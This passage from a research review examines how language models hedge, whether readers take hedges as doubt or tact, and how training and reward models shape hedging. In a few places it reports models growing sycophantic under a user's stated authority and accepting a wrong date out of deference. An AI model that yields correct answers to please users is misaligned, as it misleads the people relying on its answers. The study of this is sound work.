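If the models softened their replies only to reduce a threat to face, the softening should have faded along with the threat. It persisted, which suggests habit, as did some of the hedges in Clelland and Haigh's letters. Comparing settings cannot detect habitual softening.

The result covers a broad category, though, not just hedges. It also includes replies to work rated two hearts out of three, where some criticism is accurate. One model's reply to a poem with that rating mentioned "room for improvement in a few places", which is fair comment from someone who liked the poem but did not love it. Comparing only the hedges in replies to three-heart work would better test whether models hedge out of habit.

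The labels are another weak point. Zhao (2026), in a master's thesis with the same title, reports that the two models used as annotators assigned exactly the same set of strategies only 39.8% of the time. Their labels often didn't take the rating into account. For example, they labelled "there is still room for improvement" as an understatement whether the speaker had hated the work or liked it. The researchers inspected every label and corrected the ones they thought wrong, so the findings depend heavily on their judgement. For borderline words, they kept the models' labels.

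### Serious and frightening news

A medical question can be harder to answer kindly when the illness is serious or the patient is frightened. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) varied both factors. Posing as patients, they asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet what terms such as "rare", "possible" and "common" meant, and recorded how often each chatbot failed to give a number.

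Chatbots left out a number more often when the condition was severe (odds ratio 3.25) and when the question contained anxious language (odds ratio 4.63). At an odds ratio of 4.63, a chatbot that left out the number in half of its answers to calm questions would leave it out in about 82% of its answers to anxious ones. The effect of anxious language varied by chatbot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave no number in 42.8% of its answers to anxious questions and, if half of its 800 questions were anxious, in about 19% of its answers to calm ones. Gemini 2.0 hardly ever gave a number for either kind of question.

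The effect of anxiety is easier to interpret than the effect of severity. A doctor might reasonably call a rash and a stroke "common" at different frequencies, so severity could make the word's meaning less certain, whereas a patient's fear does not change what the doctor meant. The chatbots therefore probably did not leave out numbers because of doubt, but tact may not be the reason either. Anxious wording made answers 69% longer, so the chatbots may have given reassurance or advice instead of a number. Jackson and colleagues did not count hedges.

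When the chatbots had to give a number, the severity of the condition or anxious wording changed it by a statistically significant amount for 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and term. But some chatbots gave the same number almost every time they answered a calm question about a mild condition, so even a small change could be significant.

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, held the evidence constant by putting it in the prompt. Nine models received lists of estimated probabilities and had to describe the likelihood with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The same lists appeared in six contexts, including restaurant bookings, gambling, floods and cancer. The researchers found no systematic effect of the stakes.

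That is weaker evidence against tact than it seems. Their score depends mainly on whether a model uses stronger phrases for higher probabilities. Suppose a model calls a 65% chance of getting a restaurant table "likely" but a 65% chance of cancer "about as likely as not", and weakens its other phrases about cancer in the same way. Those phrases would still get stronger as the probability rises, so the score would hardly change, even though the model had softened all its bad news.

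GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the study, provides better evidence. It used a single phrase for each level of probability, largely regardless of context, which suggests that high stakes alone did not change its wording. But high stakes don't necessarily threaten anyone's face. In the cancer prompt, the model played a doctor using a prediction to decide on chemotherapy, and it did not have to break the news to a patient. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues say that separating poor calibration from socially appropriate hedging is an open question.

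### What users say about themselves

Users often mention who they are, which affects how models answer. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi and colleagues asked five open-weight models 50 harmless medical questions, first with no introduction and then with the user introduced as a patient, a physician or a pharmacology researcher. Answers averaged 188 words for the anonymous user, 259 for the patient, and 268 for both the physician and the researcher. The user's expertise made little difference to length, so the models seem to have responded more to the introduction itself than to the user's status.

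On another 50 questions, about safety, the experimenters recorded whether each answer contained a caveat. Caveats appeared in 90.8% of answers to anonymous users, 99.2% to patients, 94.4% to physicians and 89.6% to researchers. The experimenters had predicted fewer caveats for experts but did not find that. The patient's introduction said "I'm a patient who was just prescribed this", even when the question was about something like ladders. A model could take this as a sign that the user was on medication, which is a good reason for extra caution, so the experimenters did not attribute the higher rate for patients to being a patient.

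Sadi and colleagues found that answers were about 40% longer when users introduced themselves. A model that hedged at a constant rate per word would therefore use about 40% more hedges per answer after an introduction. The study did not score hedging by identity, but its results on length matter for any study that does.

### A 2×2 audit

An audit can use the same design as the study of doctors' letters. Suppose an auditor wants to know how a chatbot hedges when it corrects a mistake. The auditor first asks for the opening dates of many bridges, 20 times each, and picks 100 bridges whose dates the model gives consistently ("known") and 100 whose dates it does not ("unknown"). The auditor then asks about each bridge in two ways, always with a wrong date:

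- Neutral: "The book I have just bought says the bridge opened in 1930. Is that right?"
- Threatening: "The book I have just published says the bridge opened in 1930. Is that right?"

The questions differ by one word, so they are equally long and mention the same wrong date, but a correction is embarrassing only for the author. The following averages are invented to show the arithmetic:

| Hedges per answer | Neutral | Threatening | Social effect |
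|---|---|---|---|
| Known date | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Unknown date | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Epistemic effect | 1.2 | 1.2 | |

The social effect is the increase in hedges from the neutral setting to the threatening one, which is 1.4 − 0.4 = 1.0 for known dates and 2.6 − 1.6 = 1.0 for unknown ones. The epistemic effect is the increase from known to unknown dates, which is 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 in the neutral setting and 2.6 − 1.4 = 1.2 in the threatening one. The remaining 0.4 is the number of hedges the model uses for known dates in the neutral setting, where it has neither reason to hedge. These hedges could be habit, but the audit cannot show whether that habit is a form of politeness.

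The evidence for the social effect is stronger because it comes from comparing answers about the same bridges, while the evidence for the epistemic effect comes from comparing answers about different ones. Obscure bridges may differ in other ways, such as having been rebuilt, which would give the model more to qualify.

Length could also explain part of the social effect. If answers to the author were 40% longer, the same rate of hedging per word would raise the average for known dates from 0.4 to 0.56, well short of 1.4. But it would raise the average for unknown dates from 1.6 to 2.24, accounting for nearly two-thirds of the increase. The auditor should therefore report hedges per 100 words as well as per answer, and should count dispreferred markers such as "unfortunately" separately, since they can express tact too.

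In these figures the social effect is the same whether or not the model has the date. If it differed, there would be an interaction, equal to the social effect for unknown dates minus the social effect for known ones. For example, if the average for unknown dates in the threatening setting were 3.4 instead of 2.6, the social effect would be 1.8 for unknown dates and still 1.0 for known ones, an interaction of +0.8. The average social effect of 1.4 would then be too low for unknown dates and too high for known ones. If the average for unknown dates in the threatening setting were 2.0, their social effect would be 0.4 and the interaction −0.6.

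The sign of the interaction has a natural interpretation in terms of the labels for individual hedges. Each row below shows the cells in which one kind of hedge would appear:

| Reason for the hedge | Known, neutral | Known, threatening | Unknown, neutral | Unknown, threatening | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubt only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tact only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
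| Doubt or tact, either being enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Doubt and tact, both being needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

A negative interaction suggests that one "perhaps" often expresses both doubt and tact, so a model that is already hedging from doubt adds few hedges out of tact. It can also mean that a short answer has no room for more hedges. A positive interaction suggests that the model expresses some of its doubt only to the book's author, to whom the hedge is also kind, and not to the buyer. Separate hedges for doubt and tact would produce an interaction of zero, as in the invented figures. Zero could also arise if hedges that express both were as common as hedges that express doubt only when it is also kind, so that their effects cancelled out. Coders can tell these cases apart by labelling the individual hedges.

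### Checking that confidence did not change

The calculation assumes that the model is equally confident of the date whether it is answering the author or the buyer. But someone who has written a book about bridges may well know more about them than someone who bought the book, so the model could have a reason to doubt its answer when it is talking to the author. Any extra hedges would then be partly due to uncertainty.

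Social cues can even change the answer. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model read notes supporting a wrong answer. Without a note, its error rate was 0.9%. A tentatively worded note from another participant, placed after the answer options, raised it to 6.6%. An assertive note from the session's organiser, in the same place, raised it to 49.9%. Adding a false justification and moving the note before the question raised it to 90.0%. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) cites several studies in which a user's certainty or authority made models more sycophantic (inclined to agree with the user).

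The auditor should therefore estimate intrinsic confidence again in each setting, by generating 20 answers to each version of each question and removing the hedges before comparing them. The auditor must compare all the answers about a bridge with the same date, the one the model gives most often when nobody mentions a book. Otherwise the auditor could miss a complete change in the model's answer. For example, a model that says 1934 in all 20 answers to the buyer and accepts 1930 in all 20 answers to the author is perfectly consistent within each setting, but its confidence in 1934 falls from 1 to 0.

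A small audit would often miss a real change in confidence, so finding no significant difference is not enough to show that confidence stayed the same. The auditor should decide beforehand how large a change would matter, perhaps 0.05, and check that the whole confidence interval for the average change lies within that limit in either direction. With 200 bridges and 20 answers to each version, random variation in the sampled answers would leave the average change uncertain by about 0.02 in either direction, which is precise enough. Known and unknown dates need separate checks, since an uncertain answer is probably easier to change.

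If confidence did change, the auditor can estimate how much of the social effect that change explains. Suppose the model's confidence averages 0.95 for known dates and 0.45 for unknown ones. The epistemic effect is then 1.2 hedges for a 0.50 difference in confidence, or 0.24 hedges per 0.10. If confidence is 0.10 lower when the model answers the author, doubt would account for about 0.24 of the 1.0 extra hedges and tact for the other 0.76. This assumes that hedging rises at a constant rate as confidence falls, which the auditor can check by plotting hedges against confidence in the neutral setting.

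The buyer's question is the control because it contains the same wrong date and nearly the same words as the author's. Comparing the author with a user who mentions no book would be misleading, because the wrong date could have an effect without any social pressure. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) measured how often models gave up correct answers after seeing wrong ones. In six of seven datasets, wrong answers with no stated source were at least as persuasive as those attributed to minimally described people. Attributing them to experts added 12.9 percentage points.

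Repeated reviews of a piece of writing may raise different points, so the auditor can ask a closed question, such as whether the second paragraph is too long, or supply the opinion in the prompt, as Zhao and Hawkins did. Supplying it fixes which opinion the model should express, but the model is then writing on someone else's behalf and may be more or less tactful than when it gives its own opinion.

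Even if a model accepts the author's date in 20 answers out of 20, repeated sampling doesn't show whether it has lost confidence in its own date or is deferring to the author while still favouring 1934. The auditor could continue each conversation by asking which date the model would give to an archivist cataloguing the bridge. If the model returns to 1934, it probably agreed with the author out of politeness, which a count of hedges would miss.

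## What readers take a model's hedges to mean

An auditor can count a chatbot's hedges and check its confidence without learning how users interpret its answers. Suppose a model has 0.6 confidence that a contract is valid and calls it "probably valid". The wording matches the model's confidence, but a user who reads "probably" as politeness may think the model is nearly certain and sign. Or suppose the model is sure that a clause is worthless but tells the user who drafted it that it "could perhaps be stronger". A user who reads "perhaps" as doubt may leave the clause unchanged. To detect either mistake, researchers have to ask readers how sure the model seemed or observe what they do with its answers.

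### Relying on the answer or looking it up

In an early experiment of this kind, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked 25 Americans about capital cities that few people know. An AI agent called Marvin began each reply, for example with "I think it's...", and participants chose whether to rely on its answer or look it up, without seeing the answer itself. They relied on 86% of plain statements, 89% of openings that expressed certainty and about 10% of openings that expressed doubt. Individual phrases varied widely:

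| Opening | Participants who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "It is probable it's" | 24% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |

Each participant accounts for four percentage points, so small differences mean little. Most of the doubtful openings contain two hedges, so the 10% figure is a poor guide to how people treat a single everyday hedge. For example, participants split almost evenly on "I think it's".

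Three further groups of 25 participants played 50 rounds and were told after each one whether they had chosen well. In one group, Marvin hedged only wrong answers, and participants chose well 97% of the time. In another, it also hedged five right answers during the first 20 rounds, much as a polite chatbot might. Participants would have chosen well in 75% of those rounds by following the wording, but they did so in only 66%, so the needless hedges seem to have made them misjudge other answers too. They recovered to 98% once the hedges became reliable. The third group, which saw five confident wrong answers instead of the needless hedges, recovered only to 86%.

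Unlike the experiment's participants, users of a chatbot that keeps hedging politely never reach rounds with reliable hedges, and nobody tells them after each answer whether it was right. The experimenters also excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove careless ones, so ordinary users would probably do worse than the participants who remained.

What a hedge means to readers also depends on the other phrases a model uses. In *Rel-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 50 people played with two agents that shared a set of moderately confident phrases, such as "I'm pretty sure it's". One agent otherwise sounded certain and the other doubtful. Participants thought the doubtful agent less competent, yet relied on its moderate phrases about five percentage points more often, presumably because those were the most confident phrases it used. In a separate experiment, greetings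 such as "I'm happy to help!" made an agent seem much warmer but raised reliance by only 1.68% on average, so friendliness alone did not lead people to dismiss its hedges as politeness.

### Hedges that carry no information

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, let people see whole answers and check them. Their 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI, and the other three saw replies from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the questions. One of these three groups saw no hedges. In the other two, half the replies began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in a general form ("It's not clear, but it seems like...").

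| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with general hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Kim and colleagues concluded that a hedge's wording matters because the group that saw first-person hedges differed significantly from the group whose AI never hedged, while the group that saw general hedges did not. The evidence for this is thin, since the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. Hedges also lowered agreement more within the general group (from 84.7% to 70.9%) than within the first-person group (from 79.5% to 73.4%). First-person hedges did make people less willing to use the system again.

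The experimenters assigned the hedges at random, so the hedges gave readers no information about whether an answer was right. Hedges added out of habitual politeness don't either. The experiment's hedges still helped because the AI was wrong half the time, so any extra caution was useful. General hedges raised readers' accuracy by about 15 points where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 12 where it was right. On those estimates, they would do more harm than good for any system that is right more than about 57% of the time. First-person hedges raised accuracy by 8 points on wrong answers and lowered it by 3 on right ones, which puts the threshold at about 74%. Both thresholds are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis of only eight questions, but most current chatbots are well above them on everyday questions.

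### What people think a model knows

Hedges that match a model's confidence should better help readers judge whether its answer is correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this with 301 people. Participants read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, calculated from token probabilities.

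When people read the models' default explanations, they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 or 0.60, compared with 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 0.78 for GPT-4o. There may have been little in the text to detect, since Sadi and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.56 when they scored the wording of newer models' unprompted answers in 2026.

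In a second experiment, the models had to say that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", in explanations of three lengths. Readers' estimates rose with each step in stated certainty and with length, although longer explanations did not help people recognise errors. Being tactful often takes extra words, so the hedges in a polite answer could make it sound less certain while the added length makes it sound more credible.

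Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Readers' estimates in these cases were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers did not improve, because the readers mostly lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. Kim and colleagues' participants, who had links and the internet, did answer more accurately. A faithful hedge is therefore most useful to readers who can check the model's answer.

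All of these models are now old, but newer work has not closed the gap. The confidence signals that Yona and colleagues reviewed in 2026 detected errors about as well as the ones in this study. Newer work has also called into question the assumption that showing uncertainty makes people check. Kim and colleagues' participants reported more internet searches after first-person hedges, but *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on how finely to divide uncertainty information, found that people clicked fewer links and searched less when the display gave uncertainty for individual relations within an answer, and agreed with the AI more often when it gave uncertainty for individual tokens. A detailed display may give the impression that the system has already done the checking.

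### Turning hedges into numbers

Auditors cannot hire readers for every answer, so researchers have built mappings from hedges to the probabilities readers take them to mean. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* describes the largest of those discussed here, which draws on five ratings for each of 10,000 hedged sentences. A small model trained to predict these ratings had a typical error of about 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5 was off by about 14 points when asked directly, and by about 17 when given the prompt that Yona, Aharoni and Geva wrote to measure decisiveness. Errors of that size could account for much of an apparent gap between a model's words and its confidence.

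The small model's test was easier than it seems. The researchers discarded every rating more than one standard deviation from the average given by their most careful raters, which left 12,762 of 50,000. Only 1,622 sentences still had the three ratings needed for the test. Some of the discarded ratings were careless, but others may have come from people who understood the hedge differently, and a map built from the remaining ratings leaves out their disagreement.

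Models used as judges have a further bias. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) found that seven of ten models assigned probabilities to uncertainty phrases much as people do, but that the models' numbers depended far more than people's on whether the hedged statement was true. A judge that has learned when a bridge opened may therefore rate "it possibly opened in 1932" as more confident if the date is right. Hiding the date would prevent this, but hiding the whole claim would also remove the context a judge needs to recognise tact.

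### The same hedge in another language

The more often speakers hedge claims they are sure of, the less doubt a sensible listener will read into each hedge. Linguists report that Japanese speakers routinely use weak expressions where English speakers use moderate ones, so a literal translation can change an expression's strength.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested bilingual people in both English and another language, which removes differences between individuals from the comparison. The same people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English equivalent. Models also hedged more in Japanese. When asked to mark its certainty, GPT-4o used a weak expression of certainty in 59% of Japanese answers and about 4% of English ones. Because people gave Japanese hedges less weight, the extra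 hedging left Japanese users no better protected against wrong answers.

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, extended this work to seven languages. GPT-5 mini wrote answers at four levels of certainty, and the researchers chose 80 answers per language. About ten native speakers of each language read the answers and estimated the lowest and highest probability the AI seemed to give its answer of being correct. A range suits a vague word better than a single number does. The researchers fitted a probability distribution to the ranges for each answer.

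| Language | Readers kept | Average range | Answers on which the ranges formed two separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 10 | 0.47 to 0.69 | 11 of 80 |
| Hindi | 7 | 0.39 to 0.68 | 10 of 80 |
| Chinese | 8 | 0.41 to 0.66 | 1 of 80 |
| English | 10 | 0.39 to 0.61 | 11 of 80 |
| French | 10 | 0.37 to 0.63 | 4 of 80 |
| German | 10 | 0.37 to 0.61 | 3 of 80 |
| Japanese | 9 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 20 of 80 |

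Languages differed most at the extremes. Italian and Hindi speakers perceived more confidence than others in the least certain answers, and Japanese speakers perceived less in the most certain ones. But GPT-5 mini wrote the answers separately in each language, so the Japanese answers may have been worded less confidently. Rathi and colleagues' bilingual design is better evidence that readers' interpretation changes with the language.

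In most of the English splits, only one reader disagreed with the rest. In eight of the 20 Japanese splits, at least two readers were in the minority. One of those eight was over a sentence that means "I can't assert it, but it may be a". Readers seemed to disagree about whether such double hedges meant almost no confidence or moderate doubt. Some may have taken the hedges as modesty, but nobody asked them. The study's attention check could also have removed readers who did, because it excluded anyone who put the top of the range above 60% for a low-certainty answer.

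Terranova and colleagues also tested 23 versions of open models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions per language, using the readers' ratings to convert each model's hedges into probabilities. The models' probabilities for the answer letters were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten repeated answers, then hedges, then stated percentages. Asking for hedges, with examples, raised the calibration error of the letter probabilities from 0.11 to 0.28. When the researchers removed the answer options, hedges did slightly better than token probabilities, but both were very poorly calibrated, with errors around 0.5. Instruction tuning, which trains models to follow requests, improved the calibration of hedges and percentages but worsened that of the internal signals.

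English was significantly better calibrated than every other language except French. A hedge can therefore mislead a Japanese user both because the model uses it less accurately and because the reader interprets its strength differently. But these scores compare each signal with the correct answers, so they do not measure the gap between a reader's impression of an answer and the model's confidence in it.

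### Whether people hear tact from a machine

None of these studies tested whether people attribute tact to a model as they do to a doctor. The closest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who asked participants why the system had expressed uncertainty. Of the 186 who had seen hedges, 102 said it could not answer the question properly. A few suspected that the system was protecting itself, for example "to absolve it of responsibility". The paper reports no one who thought the system was being kind, but the questions were impersonal, so there was no occasion for kindness.

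An experiment could settle this by adapting the one in which a family doctor tells a patient that they will "possibly" suffer from deafness or insomnia. Half the participants would hear this from a doctor and half from a chatbot. All would estimate the probability of each condition, then rate separately how unsure, tactful and self-protective the speaker was, so that they could report more than one motive.

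The result to look for is how much higher people's estimates are for deafness than for insomnia. In the original, the gap was 0.08. If it is just as large with the chatbot, people are probably correcting for tact in both cases. If it is near zero, they take the chatbot's "possibly" literally. People may trust doctors more than chatbots, but that would raise the estimates for both conditions equally, so it would affect the raw estimates and not the gap. The experiment would need more than the original 810 participants, since a difference between two gaps is harder to detect than one gap.

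The researchers could test whether perceived tact causes the higher estimates by telling some participants that the chatbot's developer had set it to soften bad news, and others that it had been set to speak plainly. They should also ask whether participants would book a hearing test. A chatbot that copies a doctor's gentle "possibly" will lead people to underestimate serious risks if they do not expect tact from it. If they do expect tact, a chatbot that says "possibly" because it is unsure will alarm them more than the evidence warrants.

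## How training produces and removes hedges

Whether a chatbot writes "possibly" from doubt, from tact or out of habit depends largely on how its developer trained it. Training has several stages, and any of them can add or remove hedges:

1. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. The result is a base model, which continues a text but does not reliably answer questions.
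2. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, which people or other models have written.
3. In preference training, people or other models compare answers, and the model learns to write more like the ones they prefer. Some developers first train a reward model, which predicts the ratings, and then train the chatbot to score well on it. Others use direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones without a reward model.
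4. Many developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

Training can have any of these effects on hedging without the developer intending it. If the preferred answers happen to contain more hedges than the rejected ones, the model can learn to hedge more.

### Comparing a model with its earlier versions

A few developers publish a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, after each stage of training, so researchers can give every checkpoint the same prompts and see where a habit appears. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) does this with two open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, to study how alike models' answers are. Base models answer direct questions erratically, so the researchers put three worked examples before each question. They tried the examples with and without formatting such as lists, because examples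 can influence the format of the answer. A study of hedging would need to test examples with and without hedges, because hedged examples would probably make the model hedge more.

*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) studied agreement with users using checkpoints from four open pipelines. In every pipeline, training after pretraining made the model more likely to agree with an opinion stated in the prompt. The sharpest rise came at the DPO stage of OLMo 3.1 32B, where the effect of the stated opinion increased from 19 to 42 points.

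Finding the training stage that produced a hedging habit does not always reveal where the habit came from. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) explains that some of the example answers for OLMo 3's Instruct version came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and that a GPT model judged some of its preference pairs. Such a habit in OLMo 3 could have started in an OpenAI model whose training data is not public. OLMo 3 also has versions that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which would show how reinforcement learning affects hedging without example answers or preference pairs.

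Counting a word at each training stage can miss a change in how the model uses it. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), which traces the word "wait" in models' written reasoning, therefore also inserts the word at every checkpoint and compares its effect with that of a neutral filler. For hedges, a researcher could run the 2×2 audit at each checkpoint, because the total number of hedges might stay the same even if their use shifted from uncertainty to politeness.

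### Markers in the training text

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* counts epistemic markers in 10,000 news articles, 1,000 scientific papers, 50,000 Reddit comments and 500 books. Both the mix of markers and the percentages people wrote varied with the type of text. "100%" was especially common in news articles, which often quote people who say they are absolutely certain. "50%" was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers.

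Ulmer and colleagues then checked whether the markers common in these texts were also common in six commercial models' answers to exam questions. The rank correlations (Kendall's tau) were between 0.33 and 0.53. Ignoring ties, this means that about 67% to 77% of pairs of markers had the same order of frequency in the texts and the answers. But "could" is more common than "purportedly" in almost any English, so some correlation would appear whatever text the models had trained on. The researchers also could not tell whether the models had trained on these particular texts.

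For the next stage, they examined 10,000 examples from each of four datasets of instructions and answers: Aya, Tülu 3, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat. Strengtheners outnumbered weakeners in all but Tülu 3. However, neutral or ambiguous markers were the majority in every dataset except Aya, so the apparent lean towards certainty in OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat rests on a minority of the markers.

The classification also relies on a word list, which ignores context. It counts "will", "should", "likely" and "I believe" as strengtheners and "could" as a weakener, but instruction datasets contain a lot of advice, where "should" and "could" often don't indicate confidence. The counts show that the training data contains many markers of both kinds, but they don't show which function models learn from them. A better test would be to fine-tune two copies of a base model on the same example answers,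 with the tactful hedges removed from one set, and then audit both copies.

### People's ratings and the first reward models

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues found early evidence that preference training removes hedges. They compared three versions of GPT-3: a base model, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with preference training. They also compared Llama 2 base models with their chat versions. When asked for expressions of certainty, the base and fine-tuned models used more weakeners than strengtheners, and the models with preference training did the reverse.

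To find out why, they examined four datasets that developers had used to train a reward model. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so raters seemed to prefer plain statements to both hedged and emphatic ones.

This bias against hedges is small. Each comparison has one chosen and one rejected text, so a text with a weakener won about 47% of the time (4.47 ÷ 9.49), where 50% would mean no bias. The reward model's bias was much larger. Given questions about capital cities, it scored plain openings at 4.03 on average, strengthened ones at 0.82 and hedged ones at −1.86. Reward models usually convert a difference in scores into a probability of being preferred:

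probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The difference of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings corresponds to a probability of 99.7%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the texts in the datasets differed in many ways besides hedging, while the openings differed in little else. But they suggest that a reward model can learn a strong preference from a weak tendency in its data.

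Later work on preference data also found a dislike of uncertainty. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* searched six datasets for the features that best predict which answer raters choose, and "disfavoring uncertainty" was among them. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of analysis to seven datasets in *What's In My Human Feedback?* and found that preferences differed between groups of raters. For example, Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while the raters for two other datasets disliked them. Attitudes to hedging could vary in the same way.

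### Current reward models

The bias has outlasted the models Zhou and colleagues tested. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the DeBERTa-based one from the earlier study and four newer ones that were at or near the top of a standard benchmark. They wrote each answer in two ways, as "The answer is..." and as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". A good reward model, they argue, should rank the four possible combinations in this order:

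right and plain ≥ right and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and plain

The first column of results below shows how much less often each model preferred the right answer to a wrong one when the right answer was hedged. The second shows how often each model preferred a wrong answer with a hedge to the same answer without one, which it should always do. The ranges cover four sets of questions.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer |
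|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 9.4 | 27% to 39% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 6% to 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 3% to 24% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 1% to 10% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 2% to 10% |

The older model lost the least accuracy partly because its accuracy was already lower without hedges. In a related test on mathematics problems, it did no better than chance even without them. The second column avoids this problem, and there too the newer models were mostly more biased against hedges. The exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B, which preferred the hedged version of wrong answers 63% of the time on one set of general-knowledge questions.

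Fein and colleagues removed most of the bias by subtracting the direction that separated hedged answers from plain ones in a reward model's internal activations. The average loss of accuracy fell from 22.6 points to about zero, without a significant drop on the benchmark. This suggests that the reward models had been reacting to hedges largely as a feature of style, whether or not the answer warranted them.

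The test used one rather heavy hedge and questions with definite answers. It did not show whether reward models also penalise "You might want to check the passenger lists", which would be an order without the hedge.

### A model judge that increased hedging

Developers increasingly use language models as raters, and these models have also shown a bias against hedges. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that most of the judges it tested marked answers down for epistemic markers, especially weakeners, that did not affect correctness. But *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite effect in models that describe images.

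In a dataset where GPT-4V rated answers about images, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones (2,664 against 1,794) among pairs of similar length. The share of answers with any hedge differed much less (60.6% against 55.5%), so the difference came mainly from the number of hedges in each hedged answer.

The researchers then used DPO to train LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older vision-language model, on preferences from these ratings. Hedging rose on all three of their benchmarks:

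| Benchmark | Answers with a hedge before | Answers with a hedge after | Total hedges before | Total hedges after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER | 79% | 98% | 1,413 | 3,075 |
| Object HalBench | 77% | 100% | 441 | 1,046 |
| MMHal-Bench | 11% | 55% | 20 | 142 |

Some of the words they counted are not clearly hedges. "Slightly" and "relatively" can be accurate descriptions, and "suggesting" and "indicating" can introduce an inference from what the image shows. Without those four, the total across the benchmarks still roughly doubles, from 1,596 to 3,328. The totals are not adjusted for answer length, so longer answers could explain part of the rise.

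Some of the added hedging may have been warranted, because the untrained model described at least one object that was not there in 35.6% of its AMBER answers. Training reduced that share only to 32.7%. Liang and colleagues did not measure whether the new hedges fell on the claims the model was least sure of. But if 98% of answers contain a hedge, users can no longer use its presence to decide which answers to check.

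It is also uncertain how much of the rise came from GPT-4V's preferences. When the researchers relabelled the pairs by scoring how well the model's internal features for an answer matched those for the image, the preferred answers had only 1.02 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. Counting the hedges of a model trained on the relabelled pairs would show how much of the rise remained without GPT-4V's bias.

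A separate experiment tested newer judges. The researchers took 96 answers, changed phrases such as "there is" to "there appears to be", and added an introductory phrase and a sentence of filler. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 all scored the edited answers slightly higher, by 0.17 to 0.20 on average. Because the researchers made all these edits together, the filler or the introductory phrase, rather than the hedges, could have raised the scores.

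### Why ratings can push either way

The opposite results are easier to understand by working out when a hedge pays. Suppose a rater gives a plain claim 1 point if it is true and 0 if it is false. A hedge costs *a* points if the claim is true and earns *b* points if it is false. If the model's probability of being right is *p*, a plain claim earns *p* on average and a hedged one earns *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*. When *a* and *b* are positive, hedging pays if:

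*p* < *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

If the rater deducts 0.1 for hedging a true claim and gives 0.3 credit for hedging a false one, the model should hedge whenever its probability of being right is below 75%. If the rater gives no credit for hedging false claims, the model should never hedge. If the rater deducts nothing for hedging true claims, the model should hedge every claim it isn't certain of.

A rater who cannot tell whether a claim is true has to treat a hedge on it the same way whether the claim is true or false. This teaches the model either to always hedge or to never hedge, depending on the rater's taste. The problem may be common, since *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that people's overall preference scores gave fairly little weight to factual errors and inconsistencies.

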